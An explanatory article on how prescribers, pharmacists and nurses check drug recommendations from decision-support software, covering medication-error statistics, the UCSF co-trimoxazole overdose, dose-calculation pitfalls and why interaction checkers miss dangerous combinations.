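# Human review of AI drug recommendations: catching wrong doses and missed interactions before they reach the patient

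## What happens between a drug recommendation and the patient?

In human review of AI drug recommendations, a prescriber, pharmacist or nurse checks software's advice about a medicine before the patient takes it. The software, called a decision-support tool, uses patient data to advise on a drug, a dose or a risk. Some tools run on fixed rules, some on statistical models, and the newest on language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce written answers. These tools suggest doses, warn of drug interactions and review medication lists. In a pilot in one US state, an AI system recommends prescription renewals. Hospitals and doctors' surgeries have used rule-based software for much longer than the other kinds, so most of the evidence on human checking comes from it.

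### Errors, harm and their scale

A medication error is any preventable event that could lead to the wrong use of a medicine or to harm, whoever has charge of the medicine at the time. *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*, a review for the World Health Organization (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), uses the term this way. It covers a wrong dose that a pharmacist intercepts, a late tablet that makes no difference, and a fatal overdose. Preventable harm is narrower because it requires an injury from a medicine, and the injury must have an identifiable cause that somebody could have changed. A bad reaction to a first course of penicillin is harm without error, but the same reaction would be preventable if the patient's record already listed the allergy.

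Panagioti and colleagues pooled 100 studies covering 487,162 patients and found preventable harm in 5% of patients (4% in high-income countries). About a quarter of this harm was severe or life-threatening, and 53% arose at the prescribing stage. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* (Hodkinson, Tyler and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of 81 of the same studies, put the overall figure at 3%, with a confidence interval of 2 to 4%. That interval makes the evidence look more precise than it is, because the studies' results varied widely and almost none of that variation was due to chance. The rate ranged from 1% in primary care to 11% in units for elderly patients. Only five of the 100 studies in the later review came from primary care.

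Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, 72% of them with little or no potential for harm. The total includes errors at every stage, even those caught later. Their estimate of deaths comes from separate data and is much less certain. They estimated that errors directly cause 712 deaths a year, and reached 1,708 by also counting hospital deaths to which a drug only contributed. The larger figure includes the smaller, though Bone (2026), in *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?*, presents the 1,708 as additional. The estimate that 85 of the 712 deaths arise in hospital is based on a single death among 3,695 patient episodes. Under the widest assumptions that Elliott and colleagues tried, the estimate rises to 22,303 deaths a year, thirteen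 times their main estimate of 1,708.

### One prescription, stage by stage

In an invented case, an 80-year-old woman with poor kidney function takes methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. She develops a urinary infection, and a decision-support tool recommends trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. Both drugs interfere with the body's use of folate, and together they can suppress her bone marrow. This is a drug interaction, in which one drug changes the effect or blood level of another, and doctors have long known that this one is dangerous.

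The prescriber is the first person who can stop a wrong recommendation, and usually has the most information. She can examine the patient, read the diagnoses and laboratory results, and ask what else the patient takes. But she still depends on the record, which may be incomplete. For example, if a hospital clinic supplies a patient's methotrexate, the GP surgery's medication list may not include it.

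A prescriber who accepts the advice turns it into an order with a drug, dose, route, frequency and duration. This step can introduce errors even when the recommendation was right. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* (Farghali and Borycki, 2024) covers ten studies of electronic prescriptions in community pharmacies. Drop-down menus and overlong drug names made it harder to choose the right product. Text fields of different lengths in the prescriber's and the pharmacy's systems could cut off part of the instructions, and free-text notes could contradict the directions beside them. Incomplete or unclear directions were the most common reason pharmacists stepped in.

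Before the order becomes final, the software may show a warning, called an alert. The prescriber can change the order or override the alert and go ahead. Prescribers override most of the alerts they see, and an override may be the right decision. Some alerts are hard stops, which block the order unless the prescriber changes it or obtains an exception. For the woman with the infection, an interaction alert can appear only if methotrexate is on the list the software reads.

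The next step is clinical verification, in which a pharmacist checks that the drug, dose and combination suit the patient. Pharmacists in Finland have to review each prescription for dose, indication (the reason for the drug), harmful interactions, duplicates and possible overuse, according to *Identifying patient data that should be available in community pharmacies* (Laakso, Kallio and colleagues, 2026). At Singapore's National University Health System, pharmacists spend about 310 hours a week verifying inpatient orders, according to *医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护* in the Chinese-language newspaper 联合早报. The group has introduced an AI platform that gathers scattered records for them, but its output is for reference only and the pharmacist decides.

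The pharmacy then fills the order and does a product check to confirm that the medicine in the container is the one prescribed. A pharmacist, a technician or a barcode scanner can do this using only the prescription and the box. A correctly labelled box of trimethoprim would pass, because the error was in the choice of drug. Sometimes a pharmacist approves a sound prescription but a colleague puts the wrong strength in the bag. For primary care in England, Elliott and colleagues used error rates of 4.2% of items at prescribing and 3.1% at dispensing.

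In hospital, a nurse usually gives the medicine. She can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time against the chart, and can withhold the dose while she calls the pharmacy. At home, the patient or a relative is responsible for giving the medicine and has a label and a leaflet for guidance. Elliott and colleagues did not count patients' own mistakes, so the administration errors in their figures come only from hospitals and care homes. Monitoring comes after the medicine is given. A blood test some days later could reveal the woman's falling blood count, but by then it would be limiting harm that had already begun.

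### Hospital and community pharmacies

A hospital pharmacist can generally open the doctor's record, including diagnoses, kidney function and recent results. A community pharmacist often has only the prescription, a list of medicines and whatever the patient can tell her. Laakso and colleagues report that Finnish community pharmacists have direct access only to prescription and reimbursement data, and must ask the patient or contact the care team for anything else. *Physician and Pharmacist Medication Decision-Making in the Time of Electronic Health Records* reports that most of the community pharmacists interviewed in Canada could not see the reason for a prescription, the diagnostic tests or the laboratory results. Hamrouni (2023), in *UAE pharmacists' attitudes toward including diagnosis or clinical indication on prescription orders*, points out that US law requires pharmacists to assess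 whether a drug is appropriate but does not require the prescription to state what the drug is for.

Asking the patient fills the gap better for some diagnoses than for others. *Including the Reason for Use on Prescriptions Sent to Pharmacists* reports that people identify some of their diagnoses, such as diabetes, quite accurately, but that accuracy is very low for heart failure and rheumatoid arthritis. The woman on methotrexate is in the group whose answers are least reliable. A Finnish pharmacist could still find her interaction from the prescription data, since that check needs only the two drug names, but the names aren't enough to tell whether a dose is right for her kidneys.

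How much a pharmacist misses without clinical data depends heavily on the patients. *Extended Pharmacist Assessment of Medication Safety for Nursing Home Residents* reports that pharmacists found 37.7% of the medication problems they detected only when they considered the residents' diagnoses. It also cites an earlier study of emergency patients in the same region, in which medication data alone were enough to identify just 10% of adverse drug events and errors. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because emergency patients may be sicker and the earlier study gave complete records to a team that included physicians. Even in the nursing homes, though, a careful pharmacist with only a drug list would have no way to find many of the errors.

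Giving pharmacists laboratory data can help them catch unsuitable prescriptions. Chiba University Hospital in Japan began printing laboratory values relevant to each drug on its outpatient prescriptions. *Usability assessment of drug-linking laboratory data listed on prescriptions for outpatients* reports that, over four years, queries from community pharmacists averted 153 contraindicated prescriptions and 84 cases of worsening side effects. These counts don't include unsuitable prescriptions that still went through.

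Pharmacists do not fully agree on which patient data they need. Laakso and colleagues asked a panel of 20 Finnish clinical pharmacists about 39 data items. Of the 19 who answered in the first round, 15 said the data now available in community pharmacies were insufficient, but no item reached the required 80% agreement for ordinary dispensing. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress future risks, the panel agreed on a short list, with diagnoses, kidney function and blood pressure at the top. Some panelists doubted that community pharmacists had the time or competence to use more data.

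### The kinds of tool

Interaction checkers and dose-range checkers look drugs up in a knowledge base, a curated set of tables of interactions, dose limits and contraindications. An interaction checker searches it for each pair of drugs on the patient's list. A dose-range checker compares the ordered dose with a minimum and a maximum, which may vary with age, weight or kidney function. Finnish community pharmacies have databases for interactions, drugs unsuitable in old age and medicine use in kidney failure. To use the kidney failure database, the pharmacist first has to obtain a kidney test result that the pharmacy's own system does not show.

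Dose calculators work out a dose, whereas checkers only assess one. For example, at 15 mg per kilogram, a 20 kg child gets 300 mg. More elaborate calculators use a statistical model to estimate the next dose from kidney function or measured drug levels. A calculator's output can go straight into the order, so a wrong weight or unit leads to a wrong dose unless someone notices.

Other tools learn from past orders which drugs and doses usually go with which patients, and flag orders that don't fit the pattern, so no one has to write a rule in advance. Such a tool might flag a diabetes drug for a patient with no sign of diabetes, an error that an interaction table would not catch. But unusual orders are often correct, and a mistake that many prescribers make won't be flagged because it fits the pattern.

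Language models can review a patient's whole record or answer a question about treatment in prose. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested the first use, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reviewing the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model received each patient's coded history in date order. It did not have the doctors' free-text notes or a reference book to consult. It answered yes or no on whether the patient needed an intervention, and gave a probability, a list of issues with evidence, and a proposed action.

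### Measuring a tool and a check

Four measures recur in studies of these tools, and an example makes them easier to tell apart. At a hypothetical hospital, prescribers write 1,000 orders, 20 of which are wrong. The software flags 16 of the wrong orders and 49 of the 980 correct ones.

- Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tool flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of sound orders that it leaves unflagged: 931 of 980, or 95%.
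- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real problems: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- Catch rate is the share of the errors present at a check that the check stops. If prescribers correct 10 of the 16 wrong orders that the tool flagged, the alert stage has a catch rate of 10 in 20, or 50%. Ten errors go on to the pharmacist, and if she stops six, hers is 60%.

The catch rate therefore depends on both the software's sensitivity and what people do with its output. Positive predictive value depends on how common errors are. If only two in 1,000 orders were wrong, about 3% of the same software's flags would be real. Normand and colleagues, for example, deliberately included many high-risk patients in their study, so a flag from the same model would be right less often in the general population.

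Their results also show that high sensitivity does not guarantee correct advice. The model flagged every patient who had a problem (100% sensitivity), with a specificity of 83.1%, but it identified all the issues and a correct intervention in only 46.9% of patients. A flag on the right patient counts towards sensitivity even when its explanation is wrong, and a reviewer who acts on that explanation may change the wrong drug.

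### Whose error is it?

In studies, "errors caught" can refer to quite different events. In one case, the doctor chooses trimethoprim herself and the tool warns her about methotrexate. The error is human, and the open question is whether she heeds the warning. In another, as in the original example, the tool recommends trimethoprim. The tool has introduced the error, and the doctor has to doubt advice that may look complete and well reasoned. In a third, the doctor chooses trimethoprim and no alert appears, because methotrexate is missing from the medication list or the interaction is missing from the knowledge base. The tool has missed a human error, and nothing on the screen prompts her to check again.

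Automation bias occurs when people follow a tool's wrong advice, or assume an order is safe because the tool raised no alert, even though their own check would have revealed the error. A trial that counts the orders prescribers withdraw after an alert cannot measure this bias, because it includes only errors that the tool flagged. Researchers can measure how often people notice the tool's own mistakes and omissions by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a test and counting how many go unnoticed.

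## How do decision-support tools produce a wrong dose?

A dose calculator can do its arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong dose. The unit, weight or kidney result it uses may be wrong. The formula may be wrong for the drug, or the dose limit may be missing. A prescriber can also pick the wrong line from a list before any calculation starts.

### The San Francisco overdose

Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold, and confusing milligrams with milligrams per kilogram multiplies it by the patient's weight. The second error happened in 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic co-trimoxazole (Septra). The correct dose was one tablet, says Robert Wachter, the university's chief of hospital medicine, in UCSF's *Robert Wachter examines highs and lows digitizing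 health care new book* (2015). Wachter reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The tool was the rule-based ordering software in the hospital's Epic electronic record.

The boy had a rare genetic disorder and had come in for a colonoscopy. He needed one double-strength tablet, which contains 160 mg of trimethoprim and 800 mg of sulfamethoxazole (Pfizer, *SEPTRA*). The resident first entered the order in milligrams per kilogram. The pharmacist then asked her to change the entry so that the dose would be 160 mg (Salber, 2015, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*). The order form defaulted to the unit last used, so when she typed 160, meaning milligrams, it recorded 160 mg/kg.

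For a boy of about 38.5 kg, the software then calculated:

- 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg of trimethoprim
- 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The two 160s cancel, so the number of tablets equals his weight in kilograms. The same tablets also contained 30.8 g of sulfamethoxazole.

The software warned the resident that the dose was much too high, but she overrode the alert, according to ALiEM's *Book Club Digital Doctor*, a summary on a medical education site. She had already seen a great many alerts. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book, reports that even Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggers one. *Alert Fatigue*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adds that colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts.

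The order went back to the pharmacist for clinical verification. Another chapter, O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, describes how no paediatric order could reach a nurse without a pharmacist's approval. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the mistake in how the software was calculating the dose. The pharmacist was poorly placed to notice it because the new order showed 160, the number he had asked for.

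His approval sent the order to a dispensing robot, which packed 38½ tablets in barcoded wrappers, and technicians sorted the packages by ward. A hospital pharmacist quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type says the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot's output because the machine was so accurate. But that accuracy meant only that the packages matched the orders, not that the orders made sense. A person counting out 38½ tablets for one child might well have questioned the order.

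The nurse did have doubts. She was covering a ward she didn't know, and she considered asking the head nurse but saw that she was busy, according to *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), from the Boston public broadcaster GBH. When she scanned the first tablet's barcode, the screen gave the intended dose as 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The scan drew on the same order as the robot, so it was not the independent confirmation it seemed to be. The patient might have objected, but his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

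The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts that he swallowed them all, and that staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He had a major seizure but recovered. The hospital later changed the software and its procedures.

After the resident signed the order, only the pharmacist and the nurse could have judged whether the dose was right for the boy. The robot and the scanner checked only the product.

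### Default values and wrong picks

The form in San Francisco supplied a unit by default. Other forms supply a dose, a frequency or a start time. These defaults save typing but can be wrong for the patient. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox examined this in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (2020) by interviewing 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at a large hospital in the English West Midlands. The hospital had built its own rule-based system, with dose-range checks and interaction alerts.

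One senior doctor described a patient on 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the team switched from tablets to liquid. The software filled in its usual dose for the liquid, 5 mg three times a day, which raised the daily total from 10 to 15 mg. The error is small but hard for a pharmacist to spot, because 5 mg three times a day looks like an ordinary order and is wrong only compared with the patient's previous dose.

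Doctors may also leave a default dose in place when nobody knows how much the patient usually takes. A junior doctor said this happens when some patients remember taking bisoprolol, a heart drug, but not the dose. The signed order may not show that the dose was a guess.

Of the 23 prescribers, 18 mentioned picking the wrong item from a drop-down list. The item they wanted might sit next to a drug for a different condition, or the software might suggest a name after they typed the first few letters. Some thought touch screens made this worse. Alshahrani and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which a wrong menu choice produced an order for diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 70 times the required dose. A dose-range checker could catch an error of that size. It would help much less when someone picks the wrong drug, because the order form may fill in a normal dose for it.

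Correcting an order carries the same risk of error as entering it, so a corrected order needs as careful a check as a new one. In a case from AHRQ, a pharmacist noticed that a default start time would delay an antibiotic by four hours and changed it. The computer then moved the start date from Tuesday to Wednesday, which made the delay 25 hours. As in the San Francisco case, the more serious error arose while someone was fixing a smaller problem.

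### Counting the errors that software creates

Interviews can show how these errors arise but not how common they are. The best evidence here on frequency comes from *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012), which studied two teaching hospitals in Sydney before and after they switched from paper to electronic prescribing. Each hospital installed a different commercial system with limited rule-based decision support. Three independent pharmacists reviewed the medication charts every day. They called an error system-related if the software's design or functions had contributed to it and another cause, such as a doctor's lack of knowledge, was unlikely.

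On the three wards that switched, the pharmacists found 1,029 prescribing errors in 629 admissions and classed 358 (34.8%) as system-related. Eleven of the 358 were serious. Errors in strength, dose or dose unit made up 140 of the total, and the rest included wrong routes, formulations and drugs. These are errors in orders, including those that ward pharmacists later corrected, so fewer would have reached patients.

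The software was still an improvement overall. Total errors fell by between 57.5% and 66.1% on the three wards, mainly because unclear and incomplete orders almost disappeared. Serious errors fell by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 17% on three wards that stayed on paper. But clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission, although the rise was significant on only one ward. Without the system-related errors, the clinical error rate would have fallen to 0.83.

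Wrong-strength errors fell from 0.27 per admission on paper to about 0.04 at one hospital, but rose from 0.06 to about 0.24 at the other once system-related errors are included. Prescribers at the first hospital mostly chose complete, ready-written orders, while those at the second could also assemble an order from drop-down lists and free text. This may explain the difference, though the study did not test it. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that small changes, such as writing more orders in advance and listing the most common choice first, could prevent many of the errors.

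The Sydney data are from 2006 to 2010, and both products will have changed since, so the one-third share shouldn't be applied to a hospital today. The share also depends on how many other errors remain, because a system that eliminates illegible orders will have a higher share of system-related errors even if it creates no more of them.

### Wrong weights and old laboratory results

If someone types a child's weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, every dose calculated from that weight will be 2.2 times the correct dose. AHRQ's *Weighty Mistake* describes a child who was prescribed twice the right dose of an antibiotic because the weight in the record was wrong. The child's mother noticed the weight and called. If she had asked for a different medicine instead, the next prescription would probably have contained the same error.

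The pharmacy would probably not have caught the error, because its system had likely received the same wrong weight from the prescriber's system. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose from that weight gets the same answer as the software. Asking a parent what the child weighs is a better check, because the answer comes from outside the record.

Software can also flag an implausible weight when someone enters it. State of Oregon's *EPIC Weight Alert* shows a screen where someone has entered 5.2 kg for a 14-month-old girl. The software projects a weight of 10 kg and prompts the user to check the entry. This kind of check won't help when an adult has lost 10 kg since her last visit and the old weight still looks reasonable.

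Laboratory results go out of date faster. One of the English doctors described prescribing a diuretic, a drug that increases urine output, before blood results showed acute kidney injury. Even a fresh result can mislead after a sudden kidney injury. Doctors judge kidney function from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and it takes a day or more to build up in the blood.

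### Two kidney equations, two doses

Software can also go wrong when the weight and the blood result are both current. Take another invented patient, a woman of 80 who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL. She has a urinary infection and, unlike the woman in the earlier example, takes no methotrexate. The Cockcroft–Gault equation estimates her creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that her kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For a woman it is:

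(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Her values give 60 × 45 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.2), or about 27 mL/min.

The 2021 CKD-EPI equation estimates a closely related quantity, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. For a woman with creatinine above 0.7 mg/dL it is:

142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

This gives about 46 mL/min per 1.73 m². The equation has no term for weight. Its result applies to a body with a surface area of 1.73 m², and this woman is considerably smaller.

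The difference matters for co-trimoxazole because its dose changes at 30 mL/min, which falls between the two results. UCSF's *Adult Antimicrobial Dosing, Non-dialysis* halves the daily dose for several serious infections when creatinine clearance is between 15 and 30 mL/min. For urinary infections, a table in the guide's revision history gives one double-strength tablet every 12 hours above 30 mL/min and one a day between 15 and 30. The woman's dose therefore depends on which result the software uses. The table below also shows the effect of an old weight (55 kg), an old creatinine level (0.8 mg/dL) and an adjustment for her body size, assuming she is 155 cm tall.

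| What the software uses | Estimated kidney function | Double-strength tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault, current values | 27 mL/min | One a day |
| Cockcroft–Gault, old weight | 32 mL/min | One every 12 hours |
| Cockcroft–Gault, old creatinine | 40 mL/min | One every 12 hours |
| CKD-EPI, current values | 46 mL/min per 1.73 m² | One every 12 hours |
| CKD-EPI, adjusted for her size | 37 mL/min | One every 12 hours |

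Only the top row leads to the lower dose. The guide states its cut-offs as creatinine clearance, which Cockcroft–Gault estimates, so 27 is the figure to compare with them. Both figures are estimates of her kidney function, and 46 is a valid estimate of filtration, but comparing it with cut-offs for creatinine clearance is a mistake.

A reviewer could easily miss this, because the full dose is consistent with the kidney function of 46 and the cut-off of 30 shown on the screen. To find the problem, the pharmacist has to know which equation produced the 46, or notice that the patient is small and old and recalculate.

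### Missing and overly wide dose limits

A dose-range checker can stop some of these errors if it has a suitable limit and applies it to the right total. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, pharmacy computers in Pennsylvania failed to detect a number of unsafe orders after the state set up its reporting system in 2004. One patient had orders for two painkillers, Percocet and Darvocet, which both contained paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). In one day the patient took 650 mg of paracetamol from two 325 mg Percocet tablets and 3,900 mg from six 650 mg Darvocet tablets, a total of 4,550 mg. A checker with the common daily limit of 4 g would catch this overdose only if it added the two products together, because each is below the limit by itself.

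A different problem is that a single limit for all adults can miss an overdose in a lighter patient. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based tool at a Swiss hospital that uses two limits over 24 hours, 4 g and 60 mg per kilogram. The weight-based limit is the lower of the two for anyone under about 67 kg. For the 45 kg woman it is 2.7 g, so four 1 g doses in a day would pass the fixed limit but exceed the weight-based one by almost half.

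Limits that ignore age can let through much larger errors. At 15 mg/kg, a 6 kg baby should get 90 mg of paracetamol. A misplaced decimal point would make that 900 mg, which is still less than the usual adult dose of 1 g. Limits that ignore kidney function would pass the woman's double dose of co-trimoxazole, since it is the normal dose for most adults.

Tighter limits catch more wrong doses but also flag more correct ones, and as the San Francisco case showed, prescribers stop reading alerts that are usually unnecessary. Better patient data can ease this trade-off by allowing limits to account for weight and kidney function. A limit can then be strict for a frail patient without flagging the same dose in everyone else, but it depends on data fields that this section has shown to be unreliable.

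### Dosing models and unusual patients

The kidney equations are themselves statistical models fitted to groups of patients, and they work best for people who resemble those patients. An elderly woman who has lost a lot of muscle makes little creatinine, so the level in her blood can look normal even when her kidneys work poorly. Both equations would then overestimate her kidney function.

More elaborate dosing software has the same weakness. Its developers use drug levels from a group of patients to estimate how quickly a typical patient clears the drug and how much patients vary. Suppose the target for a hypothetical antibiotic is a daily exposure of 500 mg·h/L, where exposure is the daily dose divided by clearance. If the model predicts that a patient clears 4 litres an hour, it recommends 2,000 mg a day. But if she belongs to a group that the developers did not study and clears only 2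 litres an hour, her exposure will be 1,000 mg·h/L, twice the target.

A blood test lets the software adjust its estimate. Many programs do this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the model's prediction with the measurement and give more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 4 litres an hour and the measurement indicates 2. If the two have equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the new estimate is the square root of 4 × 2, or about 2.8 litres an hour. The software lowers the dose to about 1,410 mg, but the patient's exposure is still 41% above the target.

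The correction is weaker if the model was developed from a very uniform group, because it then allows for little variation between patients and gives an unusual measurement less weight. With four-fifths of the weight on the prediction, the new estimate would be about 3.5 litres an hour and the dose about 1,740 mg, which is 74% too high. More blood tests would improve the estimate, but the patient would be taking too much in the meantime. A pharmacist can catch the problem earlier by comparing the predicted level with the measured one. Here the measured exposure is double the prediction, which is a good reason to doubt that the model suits the patient.

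Machine-learning tools that copy doses from past orders can recommend the wrong dose even for common kinds of patient, because they also copy any mistake the doctors regularly made, such as not reducing the dose of co-trimoxazole for small, elderly women. Such a tool would look accurate when tested against more orders from the same doctors. Developers would find the error only by comparing the tool's advice with a dosing guide or with the patients' outcomes.

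## Why do interaction checkers miss dangerous combinations?

An interaction checker rarely fails to find a pair of drugs that its knowledge base contains. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based software as perfect at this task, unlike the language models tested in the study. Most misses have other causes. The software's list of the patient's drugs may include only one of the two, the knowledge base may lack the pair, or the hospital may have switched the warning off.

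### Clarithromycin and simvastatin

In another invented case, a 70-year-old man has taken 40 mg of simvastatin a day for years to lower his cholesterol. He gets a chest infection, and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. The body breaks down simvastatin with an enzyme called CYP3A4, which clarithromycin blocks. *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* (Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which clarithromycin raised people's total exposure to simvastatin about tenfold.

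Too much simvastatin can damage muscle. In the worst cases, called rhabdomyolysis, the muscle breaks down and its contents can injure the kidneys. FDA's *ZOCOR® (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the US label for one brand, rules out taking simvastatin with clarithromycin and advises pausing simvastatin during the antibiotic course. Medsafe's *Simvastatin Interactions and Fatal Reports* (2014) describes 14 deaths reported in New Zealand since 2000 among people who took simvastatin with an interacting drug. The reaction caused seven of the deaths, and simvastatin may have contributed to the rest. Most often, a patient on long-term simvastatin had started an antifungal or a macrolide, the family of antibiotics that includes clarithromycin.

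To warn the man's doctor, the software has to complete five steps:

1. Assemble a list of the patient's medicines.
2. Convert each product name to a code for its active ingredient.
3. Look up each pair of ingredients in the knowledge base.
4. Compare the pair's severity grade with the threshold for showing an alert.
5. Display the alert to someone who can act on it.

If any one step fails, the doctor gets no alert, so small failure rates add up. If each of the five steps worked for 98% of dangerous pairs, independently of the others, the doctor would get an alert for about 90% of them (0.98⁵).

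### Incomplete lists and unmapped products

The man may buy his simvastatin from an online pharmacy and take the new prescription to a shop near the surgery. If that shop's software holds only its own records, his medication list there will include clarithromycin but not simvastatin, so the software can't flag the interaction. Some interacting substances, such as grapefruit juice, are unlikely to appear on any list. Grapefruit juice can raise simvastatin levels, and the FDA label includes advice for patients to avoid it.

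Hospitals try to fill the gaps at admission by asking staff to verify what each patient takes at home. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes software that prompts them to do so. Because of a design problem, the prompt interrupted doctors who opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part.

The second step depends on codes. Zocor and generic simvastatin need the same ingredient code, and a tablet that combines simvastatin with ezetimibe, another cholesterol drug, needs two. If the software has no code for a product, it can't look up that product's interactions, even though the name is on the screen. In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) tried to match drug names from three reference sources to RxNorm,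 the standard US list of drug names, and an extension of it. Some names were in neither list, and others, such as "insulins", were too general to match. The researchers left out every pair that included an unmatched drug, and a checker that relied on the same codes would miss those pairs too.

Checkers can also miss a dangerous combination when the two drugs are taken by different routes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an organisation whose software warned about duplicate treatment only if both drugs had the same route. This was sensible for ketoconazole tablets and ketoconazole shampoo, but the setting applied to every drug. A doctor could prescribe an injected anticoagulant, which prevents blood clots, to someone already taking one by mouth without getting an alert.

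### Disagreement between knowledge bases

Knowledge bases differ greatly in which drug pairs they contain. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues compared First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (2017). Together these held 8.6 million pairs, but only 5% were in all three. The study counted pairs of specific products, so one disagreement about two ingredients can appear many times. For example, three strengths of simvastatin and two of an antibiotic make six pairs.

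Kontsioti and colleagues avoided this problem by counting pairs of ingredients. They compared Micromedex with the British National Formulary (BNF) and the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and found almost as little overlap, partly because Micromedex lists interactions for about twice as many ingredients as either of the others. When they considered only ingredients that all three sources included, the overlap rose to 16%.

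Two narrower comparisons gave similar results. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland, and *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* covers only the medicines taken by one group of patients.

| Comparison | Pairs in total | In all three sources | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | 8.6 million (products) | 5% | 79% |
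| Kontsioti and colleagues, all ingredients | 121,351 | 6% | 78% |
| Same study, shared ingredients only | 44,719 | 16% | 56% |
| Oral anticoagulants | 2,496 | 13% | 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1,684 | 19% | 53% |

The knowledge bases are more reliable for the worst interactions than these figures suggest. Fung and colleagues also compared the products with a US government list of highly significant interactions, using a set of real prescriptions. Each commercial product covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that the government list would have produced. The products differed much more in the total number of alerts they would have shown: 25 per 1,000 prescriptions for First DataBank, 84 for Multum and 145 for Micromedex. A hospital's choice of product may therefore have less effect on whether a well-known danger is in the tables than on how many other warnings appear alongside it.

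### Why experts grade the same pair differently

Some of the disagreement over severity arises because the scales measure different things. The BNF grades an interaction by how badly it could harm the patient, while the French Thesaurus grades it by what the prescriber should do. A potentially fatal interaction that can be managed with regular blood tests might be "severe" in the BNF but need only "precautions for use" in the Thesaurus. Kontsioti and colleagues found that the BNF rates about a quarter of its interactions as severe, whereas the Thesaurus rates 8% as contraindicated.

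Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. They accept that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, but it is harder to say how often this injures someone. Mesgarpour and colleagues examined Austrian insurance records for 28,484 courses of clarithromycin. Patients who also took a statin that CYP3A4 breaks down were about twice as likely to be hospitalized or die within 30 days. But statin users were on average almost 20 years older and much more likely to have heart disease. After the researchers adjusted for age, illness and other antibiotics, the relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.22.

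A Canadian study they cite reached the opposite conclusion. It compared older statin users who received clarithromycin or a similar antibiotic with others who received azithromycin, which does not block the enzyme. The first group was 2.17 times as likely to be hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis and 1.56 times as likely to die.

The Austrian study is weak evidence that the combination is safe. It counted hospital admissions for any reason, and there were 206 admissions or deaths among the 2,317 patients on both drugs. Two extra cases of rhabdomyolysis would have raised that total by only 1%. The records also couldn't show whether doctors had told patients to pause their simvastatin, as the label recommends. The Canadian study is a better guide to the risk of the injury expected from the pharmacology because it measured that injury directly.

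Even so, the injury is rare. According to US reports that Mesgarpour and colleagues cite, doctors reported about 4 cases of rhabdomyolysis per million simvastatin prescriptions when patients also took a drug that blocks CYP3A4, and 0.6 per million when they did not. Such reports miss many cases. An editor who gives most weight to the injury's potential severity will grade the pair higher than one who gives most weight to its rarity.

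### Warnings switched off to reduce noise

A hospital decides which grades are serious enough to interrupt a doctor. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium does this with a knowledge base that has eight grades. A group of doctors and pharmacists reviews and reclassifies the drug pairs in the top three grades. For a "very severe" pair, the doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password before going ahead. A "severe" pair produces a pop-up that requires no reason. Everything else, including all pairs in the lower five grades, appears only in an information bar that the doctor may never read.

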